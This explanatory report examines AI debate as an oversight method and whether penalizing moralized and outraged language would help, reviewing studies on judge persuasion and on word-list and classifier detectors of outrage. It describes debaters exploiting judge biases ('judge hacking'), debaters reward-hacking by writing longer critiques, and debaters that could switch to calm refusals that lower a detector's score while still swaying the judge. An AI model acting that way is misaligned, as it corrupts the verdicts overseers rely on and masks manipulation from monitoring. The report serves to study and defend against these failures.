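# Detecting and penalizing moralized and outrage language in AI debate

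## What is AI debate, and why penalize moral outrage in it?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

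Developers commonly train language models by having people compare two outputs, then making the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell which output is better. If a system writes a long proof or a plan for a city budget, a reviewer may miss a flaw in it, and training then rewards work that only looks right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In debate, a second system, about as capable as the first, looks for the flaw and is rewarded for convincing the judge.

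A debater can win over the judge by giving better reasons, or by making the other side's position look so shameful that the judge never weighs it. Penalizing moralized and outraged language is one possible way to counter the second tactic.

### How a debate runs

Protocols differ in detail, but most go through the same five steps.

1. Both debaters (the two AI systems) receive the same question, in most experiments one with two possible answers.
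2. Each debater takes a side. In the original design the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Later protocols mostly assign the sides, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did in experiments it reported in 2023. If the question has a right answer, one debater then has to defend a wrong one.
3. The debaters make their speeches, in turn or at the same time. In the experiments of Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, and then a second speech that could answer it.
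4. The judge, a person or an AI model, reads the transcript and picks a winner. Arnesen and colleagues' judge also stated its confidence, from 50 to 100 percent.
5. The verdict sets each debater's reward, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Training then makes speeches of the winning kind more frequent.

The two debaters are usually copies of one model, which therefore learns by arguing against itself.

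Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge might have thought the matter settled, until the other debater brought up a fact the judge had overlooked. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

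### The hope behind it

The method relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

Their clearest example is a debater who states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous bound, which the judge cannot count. The debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two halves has a false count. The opponent names that half, the debater splits it again, and the process repeats. For a bound of a hundred digits, about 330 halvings reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge can test whether that number is prime. The judge checks only this one step of a computation far too large to repeat, and relies on the opponent's incentive to pick a false half each time.

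In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle problems in the class NP after hearing one system's answer and its supporting evidence. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, it can settle problems in PSPACE, the (probably much larger) class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no time limit. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since nobody expects trained models to play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six random pixels identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each declared an answer and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

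Later results with people are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), laypeople judged claims about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer unopposed. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved by about 5.5 points in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

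### What the judge has to do

The prime-number game ends with a test that the judge cannot get wrong, but a debate in ordinary language ends with a person or a model deciding who made the better case. Such a debate can work as hoped only if the judge bases that decision on the reasons given.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research assistant honest. One of their key assumptions is that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. They also restrict the assistant to conceptual and empirical research questions that don't involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased on these questions.

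Irving and colleagues had similar doubts at the start. They asked whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also described a debater who makes two points, one emotionally convincing and one weaker. The opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, which should be enough to win under their rules, but the judge is tempted to keep believing the emotional one.

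Later work gives these doubts some support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric can sway human judges in debates about detective stories. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems that learn to exploit a judge's biases. Requiring debaters to tell the truth would not be enough to prevent this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater who makes only correct claims still chooses which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order.

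Moral questions make all of this harder, and leaving them out is not an obvious solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their paper on this work, lists "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, because these tasks have no answer key. But the most careful argument for debate excludes these questions, on which moral language can have the most influence.

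### One question, three speeches

Suppose a city can afford either a neonatal unit, which is a hospital ward for newborns who need intensive care, or a flood wall along its river. One debater argues for the unit and its opponent argues for the wall. The choice has no established right answer, but many of the factual questions behind it do, such as how many newborns the unit would save, how often the river floods, and what each project costs. The first debater might give any of the following three speeches, which use invented figures.

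Speech A argues from lives saved per dollar:

> The unit costs $40 million and would save about 80 newborns over twenty years. The flood wall costs the same and would save about 25 people. A dollar spent on the unit saves roughly three times as many lives.

Speech B is outraged:

> It is shameful to put a price on babies. Anyone who would let newborns die for a heap of concrete disgusts me, and voters should throw them out of office.

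Speech C is calm:

> Cost comparisons do not apply to the survival of newborns. A city meets its duty to them first, then decides how to spend what remains, on flood defences or anything else.

In both speeches B and C, the message to the judge is to stop comparing, but only B sounds angry. Five terms help distinguish a speech's tone from what it does.

| Term | Meaning | Speech A | Speech B | Speech C |
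|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral-emotional language | Words that carry both a moral judgment and an emotion, such as "shameful" or "disgusting" | No | Yes | No |
| Moral outrage | Anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, joined to blame or a wish to punish | No | Yes | No |
| Moralization | The use of a moral value to justify a demand or position, with or without emotional words | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
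| Taboo tradeoff | A comparison that sets something held sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money | Makes one | Condemns it | Rules it out |
| Unthinkability framing | Presenting an option as one that a decent person would not even weigh, so that nobody compares its merits | No | Yes | Yes |

Speech A gets a "slightly" for moralization because it assumes that saving lives is good and that saving more is better. Almost any argument about public spending moralizes to that extent. Moralization blocks a debate only when it becomes a reason not to consider the other side. A debater who says that fairness requires the city to protect its poorest district first moralizes more openly than Speech A, but the judge can still compare the two projects.

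Moral-emotional language and moral outrage usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An engineer who admits to being ashamed of an error in the flood survey uses a moral-emotional word but attacks nobody. "You would watch them die and sleep well, and voters will remember your name" expresses outrage, though hardly any of its words carry a moral judgment on their own.

### Why comparing can look shameful

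The term "taboo tradeoff" comes from psychology. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked what their children are worth in money find the question offensive, not just hard to answer. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) explain the underlying idea of a sacred value, which a community treats as so important that even weighing it against ordinary goods betrays it ("to compare is to destroy"). They describe the outrage that follows as having three parts, all of which appear within two sentences of Speech B: harsh judgments of the offender's character, anger or contempt, and support for punishment.

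In one of their experiments, people were more outraged by a decision to save a boy's life when the decision-maker had first considered the alternative at length. The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he made it only after much thought. When he chose to save the boy, participants' outrage averaged 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7 if he had decided quickly, and 3.43 if he had thought for a long time.

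Other participants read a version with two sick boys and one available liver. They were less outraged by a slow decision (3.18) than by a quick one (4.37), the opposite of the earlier pattern. The researchers call a choice between two sacred things a tragic tradeoff, and people seem to want a decision-maker to agonize over it.

The city's choice is closer to choosing between the two boys than between the boy and the million dollars, since floods kill people too. The speaker in Speech B hides this by calling the wall a heap of concrete, and much of the speech's force comes from that description. An opponent might counter it by talking about the families who live by the river. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone reframes it as routine or tragic. So the condemnation depends a good deal on how a speaker describes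 the options, and a debater trained to win has good reason to try different descriptions.

An opponent can answer Speech A with the kind of correction debate is supposed to produce. It can show, for example, that a regional hospital already treats most of the sickest newborns, so the new unit would save 20 of them rather than 80. Speeches B and C contain no figure to correct, and the opponent first has to argue that comparing is permissible at all. This puts it in a similar position to Robert when he thinks the decision over. A judge might hold this against the opponent, but that is an inference from the experiment, whose participants rated a fictional manager and had no arguments to assess.

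### The penalty

The proposal is to run a detector of moral and outrage language over each speech and to lower the debater's reward as the detector's score rises. Kenton and colleagues used a similar penalty for length in debate training. In early runs, the debater that criticized solutions wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. They imposed a word limit and took away reward for exceeding it, which stopped the exploitation but sometimes made critiques too short to make their point clearly. Outrage is harder to penalize fairly than length, because a program can't measure it without error and because it is sometimes deserved.

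The first worry is that the penalty would fall on arguments that ought to win. Suppose the opponent discovers that the hospital counted the same newborns twice to inflate its figures, and calls this disgraceful. The accusation is relevant and true, and the word fits. A detector that scores wording would still penalize it, and a debater in training might learn to leave such accusations out, or to make them so mildly that the judge misses their importance.

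The second worry is that the penalty would turn Speech B into Speech C. A debater that loses reward for "shameful" and "disgusts" can change those words and still refuse to compare, and that refusal may have been what won the debate. The detector's score would then fall, and anyone watching it would conclude that the debates had become more reasonable, while the judge was still being told to ignore the flood wall. Speech C might even work better than Speech B on some judges, because they can tell from an outburst that the debater is appealing to their feelings.

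## Does moralized or outraged language sway judges?

How much a penalty could achieve depends on how many verdicts outrage changes. No experiment seems to have added moral outrage to one side of an AI debate and counted the verdicts that changed. But researchers have tested other rhetorical tactics in debates, different levels of emotion in written arguments, and moral appeals in conversations with chatbots. Their results suggest that outrage has at most a moderate effect on political questions and may even backfire on factual ones.

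Research on social media is less useful here. Posts with moral-emotional words spread further, but people can share a post they already agreed with, while a judge has to read both cases and choose between them.

### Rhetorical tactics in detective debates

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. They had two language models debate who the culprit was in four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both described the scene, made their accusations, and then replied to each other. The researchers made sixteen altered versions of each story's plain debate, for a total of 68 debates including the originals. In each altered version, one side used one of four tactics in its accusation and reply.

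| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift toward the debater's side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Placed favorable information early, to color the judge's view of the rest | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 points |

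Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right. Together, the four tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which would raise a side's share of the verdicts in an evenly matched debate from 50% to about 59%. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, because relatively few people saw each one, and the estimated effects are too close together to rank.

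Speaking order mattered more. People named the right culprit 63% of the time when the debater who accused him spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second.

None of this tests outrage. The closest thing was moral equivalence, one of the seven fallacies, which treats a minor wrong as equal to a grave one, but the estimate for fallacies covers all seven together. The researchers also left out stories about serious crimes to spare participants discomfort, so the cases gave debaters little to be outraged about.

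The 8.6 points probably overstate what a typical attempt at these tactics would achieve. Liu and colleagues showed every altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one of them moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection matters less for predicting what trained debaters would do, since training also favors tactics that win.

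The opponent in these debates could not object to the tactic, because the researchers left its speeches unchanged. An objection might have helped. After giving their verdicts, 88 participants correctly identified the side that had used a tactic. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who already distrusted one side may have found it easier to fault, so the gap doesn't prove that noticing a tactic protects a judge. If noticing does protect judges, outrage should be among the easier tactics to resist, because it is much more visible than anchoring.

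### Turning the emotion up and down

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) did vary emotion, but in single arguments rather than debates. The experiment started from pairs of arguments that took the same side on the same topic, one emotional and one not. For the neonatal unit, one argument might describe a newborn struggling to breathe and the other might give admission figures.

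They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the emotional argument in a flatter tone and the flat one with more feeling, while keeping the content. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content. Five people judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, first in the original pair and then in the pairs with rewrites. If the description of the newborn beats the figures but loses to them when rewritten in a flatter tone, the emotion was helping it. Chen and Eger avoided asking people to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because the answer might then reflect what people think emotion should do.

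They did this for 250 pairs, 50 from each of five collections:

- British parliamentary debates on bills about families and animals
- British parliamentary debates on wars, refugees and migration
- German parliamentary debates on the same three subjects
- English arguments from an online portal
- German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, from an earlier research project

In every collection, between 54% and 62% of judgments stayed the same when the emotion changed. The rest depended heavily on the kind of argument. In the three parliamentary collections, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. In the debates on war and migration, for example, it helped in 25% of the British comparisons and 20% of the German ones. For the online arguments, it helped in roughly 18% of comparisons and hurt in about as many. In the last German collection, it helped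 in only 14% of comparisons and hurt in 30%. Chen and Eger suggest this may be because those topics called for factual evidence.

Some of these changes are probably noise. When two arguments are almost equally convincing, a person can choose differently from one day to the next, which would produce about as many gains as losses, as with the online arguments. The difference between how often emotion helped and how often it hurt is therefore a better measure of its effect than the share of judgments that changed.

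Even the 8-point gap may not apply to outrage. Chen and Eger measured how strongly an argument made people feel, without separating anger from fear, pity or joy. They cite Greschner and Klinger's earlier work on German arguments, in which joy and pride made an argument more convincing and anger made it less so. Speech B contains both pity for the newborns and anger at anyone who would choose the wall, and these could have opposite effects on a judge.

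The two arguments in a pair also supported the same conclusion, so neither attacked the other. A debater who uses outrage is trying to discredit the opponent's option, and an experiment without an opponent can't show how well that works.

### Do AI judges react differently?

Debate training often uses an AI model as the judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 language models, the strongest being GPT-4o and roughly 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. Overall, the models reacted much as people did. Between 48% and 68% of their judgments stayed the same when the emotion changed, and for all but one model, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt it.

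But the models did not react to the same arguments as the people. Chen and Eger measured how well each model predicted the human majority's choices using macro F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the three possible answers gives about 0.33. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.49. A developer who tested a penalty only against AI judges could get the average effect about right and still be wrong about which speeches sway people.

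The wording of the prompt also affected some models' judgments. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model marked arguments down for emotion more often than up. A developer might therefore be able to make a judge less receptive to emotion just by changing its instructions, although both models were already weak when Chen and Eger tested them.

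Newer models seem harder to sway. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a parent who cut a teenage daughter off from the internet did so "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness." Seven models rated how acceptable the behavior was on a scale from 1 to 7.

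Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Gemini 3 Flash gave slightly lower ratings with either kind of emotion. In a second test, which used clearly reasonable and clearly unreasonable claims, adding emotion made the unreasonable claims come out ahead in up to 20% of cases for the most easily swayed model, but in only 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Four people who rated 100 of the Reddit dilemmas showed no consistent reaction, and on average were slightly more lenient when the emotion was negative.

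This helps developers who can use a strong judge, but debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, so the results for small models still matter. The dilemmas also described the emotions of the person who had acted, whereas in a debate the speaker is angry at somebody else. Anger and disgust strongly lowered the ratings, but this doesn't show whether a model would side with an angry accuser.

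Emotional appeals can backfire with AI judges too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in controversial American criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions. A defendant's emotional statement could lead to a harsher verdict, apparently because the simulated jurors took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. However, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists appeals to pity among seven techniques that can bias AI graders. Neither result transfers directly to debate, because a defendant or student pleading for leniency has an obvious personal stake, unlike a debater that denounces its opponent on behalf of newborns.

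A calm explanation may sway AI judges as much as heated language does. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models judged answers to questions about images. An ordinary, plausible explanation of an answer shifted their judgments about as much on average as a deliberate attempt at persuasion. If debates work the same way, debaters penalized for heated language would still keep much of their ability to mislead judges.

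### Moral appeals against factual claims

Language models seem to use plenty of moral language. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Carrasco-Farré in which models engaged more deeply with moral language than people did and used more complex grammar. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites the same study as finding that the models' arguments were harder to read. A debater might therefore moralize a lot before any training rewards it. But we can't tell from how often models use moral language whether it persuades anyone.

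The best evidence on that point comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. With the plainest, which was to be as persuasive as possible, the model moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With an instruction to provide facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds, moved people significantly less than the plain instruction did.

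Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. The number of claims that a fact-checker could verify or refute accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. In one condition, the researchers generated at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. This procedure is a mild version of what debate training does, and it seems to have favored more claims, including false ones. The researchers did not report whether it also favored more moral language.

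A second set of experiments compared AI with expert persuaders. Earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found an average difference between AI and people close to zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had beaten 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points.

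The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and typing speed, it made only about 12 claims and tied with the debaters, who by then had practiced against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, but it held among people and among models separately.

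The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Strong wording may still help in some settings. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders steer people toward right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude succeeded more often, and part of its lead was associated with its use of words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally." Positive or negative wording did not explain the lead. Hackenburg and Wagner's team looked for a similar effect of certainty in their own data but found none. A debater can also express certainty without outrage.

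All of these results come from quizzes and policy questions, and they may not hold for deeper moral convictions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research in which reasoning without emotional resonance often failed to change people's moral positions. Moral reframing is also much gentler than outrage, since it appeals to the listener's values without accusing anyone.

The people in these conversations also heard only one side. In the 2026 experiments, they were very poor at spotting false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. In a debate, an opponent could point out the false claims.

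If both debaters had the same word limit, neither could win by writing more, and every sentence of outrage would take up space that a factual claim could have filled. If factual claims persuade as well as these experiments suggest, a debater in training might cut much of its outrage even without a penalty, because it would win more debates by using facts.

### How much a penalty could remove

A rough upper estimate of the penalty's effect on verdicts is 8 or 9 percentage points, in political debates where only one side uses outrage. This assumes that outrage works about as well as the tactics in the detective debates, which moved verdicts by 8.6 points. Chen and Eger's parliamentary arguments give a similar number, 8 points, but it measures how often emotion made an argument more convincing, not how often it won a debate. The detective result has a wide margin of error, so an effect of 3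 or 14 points would not be surprising. The estimate also assumes that the penalty removes the persuasive effect along with the words, which would be false if debaters switched from Speech B to Speech C.

The penalty would probably remove much less on factual questions. In at least one German collection, emotion weakened arguments on such topics more often than it strengthened them. A debater that loses because of its outrage already gets a lower reward, so training should discourage outrage without a detector. A penalty helps only where outrage wins, which is probably on questions about values and with judges who respond to it.

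The benefit shrinks further if both debaters use outrage, as is likely when they are copies of one model, because their outrage may partly cancel out. The remaining advantage goes to the side whose position lends itself better to outrage. In the city's debate, that is the side arguing for the neonatal unit, since it is easier to condemn someone for letting newborns die than for leaving a river without a wall. Most of the penalty's benefit would come in lopsided debates like this one.

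An average of 8 points could also include a few debates in which outrage decides almost everything. Those debates may involve taboo tradeoffs, like the one in Tetlock and colleagues' hospital story. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges in an AI debate react as strongly as that story's readers when one side proposes such a tradeoff and the other calls it shameful. If they do, the average would understate how much a penalty could help on the questions it is meant for.

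## How do word lists and trained classifiers find moral outrage, and how often are they right?

A developer who wants to penalize outrage needs a program to score each speech for it. The oldest such programs count words from a list. Later ones are classifiers, which are models trained on human-labeled examples to sort texts into categories. Researchers built most of these tools to study social media, where they can average over thousands or millions of posts. A penalty would apply to one speech at a time, so each mistake would matter more.

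### Building and using a word list

Most moral word lists start from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, psychologists assigned nearly 600 words to these foundations by hand. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger successors. For version 2.0, a program expanded the expert lists to more than 2,000 words by searching for words that people use in similar contexts. The extended dictionary has about 3,200 words, drawn from 1,010 news articles in which readers highlighted the passages that expressed each foundation. Each word has a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation.

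Scoring a text takes three steps.

1. The program splits the text into words.
2. It looks up each word and adds one to the count of the matching foundation. With the extended dictionary, it adds the word's weights instead.
3. It divides each count by the number of words in the text, or, with the extended dictionary, by the number of words that matched.

These dictionaries cover every kind of moral language, including praise. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) made a narrower list from the words that appeared in both a moral dictionary and an emotion dictionary. It had 159 moral-emotional words, such as "hate." Another 329 words were only moral, such as "duty," and 819 were only emotional, such as "fear." To check the result, they showed 50 people unlabeled samples from the three groups and asked which best combined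 morality and emotion. The moral-emotional words got 76% of the votes.

The 159 words include "greed," "fight," "safe" and "shame," according to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) also mentions "kill," "protest" and "compassion."

### Scoring the three speeches by hand

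Suppose a program counts every word that begins with one of these eight words or with "disgust." It separately counts "duty" as a purely moral word. The three speeches from the city's debate then score as follows.

| | Speech A (lives per dollar) | Speech B (outraged) | Speech C (calm refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Moral-emotional words | 0 | 2 ("shameful," "disgusts") | 0 |
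| Moral-emotional share | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Purely moral words | 0 | 0 | 1 ("duty") |

The count correctly singles out Speech B. But it gives Speech C the same moral-emotional score as Speech A, even though the debater in Speech C tells the judge not to compare the projects at all. The only trace of this in the count is "duty," a purely moral word. A developer who penalized purely moral words to catch speeches like C would also penalize many ordinary arguments about what a city owes its residents.

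Even the result for Speech B depends on the matching rule. A program that matched only the exact words "shame" and "disgust" would miss "shameful" and "disgusts" and give Speech B a score of zero. Real lists have gaps like this. Nguyen and colleagues found that version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary contains "deify" but not "deified."

Counting listed words also flags sentences that express no outrage. One of the seven words in "The wall would keep riverside families safe" is on the list, which is twice the rate of Speech B. So is one of the six words in "A flood could kill 25 people." Both sentences are factual claims that the judge needs to hear. Counting can also miss outrage, as when it gives "You would watch them die and sleep well, and voters will remember your name" a score of zero.

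Word lists also miss sarcasm. Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, used a popular word-counting program, LIWC, to detect the start of 21 waves of outrage on Twitter. When they read samples of the tweets, they found that the program had missed many cynical statements. They decided to track pronouns as well, since people who join in an attack may talk less about themselves and more about their target. A word count would also miss the sarcasm if a debater said, "How kind of my opponent to remember the newborns at all."

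### What the 2017 list predicted

Brady and colleagues used their list to study how political messages spread in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change, after they adjusted for factors such as how many followers the tweet's author had.

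Both outrage and positive language contributed to these effects. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. To penalize outrage, a developer would first have to remove the positive words from the list.

Burton and colleagues tried the same list on six other collections of tweets, about topics such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. When they applied the original adjustments to those two, the effect remained in only one. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In five of the six collections, this count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. A large collection of tweets contains many accidental correlations,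 so a significant result in one collection is weak evidence.

The original effect has held up better since then, though at a smaller size. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages in a preregistered study and found a 15% increase per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase, with a 95% interval from 6% to 19%. They found the effect again when they measured moral-emotional content with GPT-3.5 instead of the word list. The effect still seems to depend on the topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that it weakened or reversed when the issue was structural governance rather than individual conduct.

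Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran experiments to address the worry that the correlations were accidental, and concluded that moral-emotional wording influences what people intend to share. They also found that people saw partisans who shared such messages as less open-minded. If a judge sees an outraged debater the same way, the debater may lose some credibility.

These results provide little evidence about how well the list detects outrage, because a list can predict sharing on average and still mislabel a large fraction of individual posts. For a penalty, the better test is whether a tool's scores agree with the judgments of people who have read the text.

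### Why counting words falls short

Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison for the three moral foundations dictionaries. They first found that the dictionaries differ in which words they list as moral. The original and version 2.0 share only 281 words, fewer than half of those in the original. Almost 90% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither of the others.

The number of matches also depended heavily on length. Across a large set of Reddit posts, the correlation between length and number of matches was 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extended one. A penalty on raw counts from the extended dictionary would therefore penalize little more than length. Dividing by length fixes this, but a debater could then halve the score of Speech B by adding thirty neutral words.

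Some entries reflect the assumptions of the people who made the lists. Version 2.0 links "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so a speech that mentioned the mothers on a neonatal ward would score higher for care whatever it argued. The word "refuse" alone was enough for a 140-word post to score on authority.

As an alternative, Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer, five classifiers that each detect one moral foundation. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that takes each word's context into account, and trained it further on 87,135 labeled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. They measured how well each method ranked texts that were not in the training data. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text that expresses a foundation higher than a randomly chosen text that does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

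Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the moral foundation. A simpler trained model scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and word counts scored lower. The weakest method compared the average meaning of a text's words with that of a few typical moral words. It scored between 0.51 and 0.59, hardly better than guessing.

Mformer scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on 320 arguments from two online debate platforms, without further training. It scored lower, between 0.65 and 0.80, on two collections of short moral rules such as "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war." Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to unreliable labels. For example, Mformer gave that rule a high fairness score, but people had not labeled it as a matter of fairness.

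The choice of tool can change what a researcher concludes. In Reddit posts about family and marriage, version 2.0 identified four of the five foundations as prominent, while Mformer identified only loyalty.

Mformer detects moral content regardless of tone. It gave a near-perfect sanctity score to a tweet about the "sacred human dignity of every single life," although the tweet attacks nobody. It might detect the moral appeal in Speech C, which a list of moral-emotional words misses, but it can't distinguish between a debater using a moral value as one reason among others and using it as grounds to stop comparing.

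### A classifier trained on outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built the Digital Outrage Classifier to detect outrage itself. They told the people who labeled its training data to look for three things: a response to a perceived violation of the writer's personal morals, emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and blame or a wish to punish. Speech B fits this definition but Speech C does not, so even a perfect detector of this kind of outrage would not flag Speech C.

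The training data came from 26,000 tweets about five American controversies.

| Controversy | Tweets | Share with outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court | 16,000 | 52.0% |
| Students from Covington, filmed in a confrontation with a Native American man | 2,500 | 26.4% |
| United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger | 2,500 | 20.1% |
| The actor Jussie Smollett, whom police accused of staging an attack on himself | 2,500 | 23.0% |
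| The ban on transgender people in the military | 2,500 | 52.6% |

Ten trained crowdworkers, five liberals and five conservatives, labeled each Kavanaugh tweet. Experts labeled the other 10,000 tweets. Raters in politically mixed groups of five agreed with one another (reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect) about as well as raters in groups from one side (0.70). Liberals and conservatives therefore seem to have recognized outrage in much the same way, at least in these tweets.

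The classifier turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. It feeds the vectors into a recurrent neural network, which processes a tweet word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. This lets it treat "shameful" and "not shameful" differently, which a simple count of outrage words cannot do.

Brady and colleagues split the tweets into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. It labeled 75% of the tweets correctly and had an F1 score of 0.71. It also appeared to match human experts. On a sample of 500 tweets, eight experts had a combined reliability of 0.88, and replacing one of them with the classifier gave 0.87.

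This comparison is a weak test of the classifier because the 0.88 describes the average of eight people's ratings, and replacing one rater can't change that average much. The usual formula for converting it to the reliability of one rater gives 0.88 / (8 − 7 × 0.88), or about 0.48. So even trained experts agree only moderately as individuals, and a classifier can perform about as well as one of them and still make many debatable calls.

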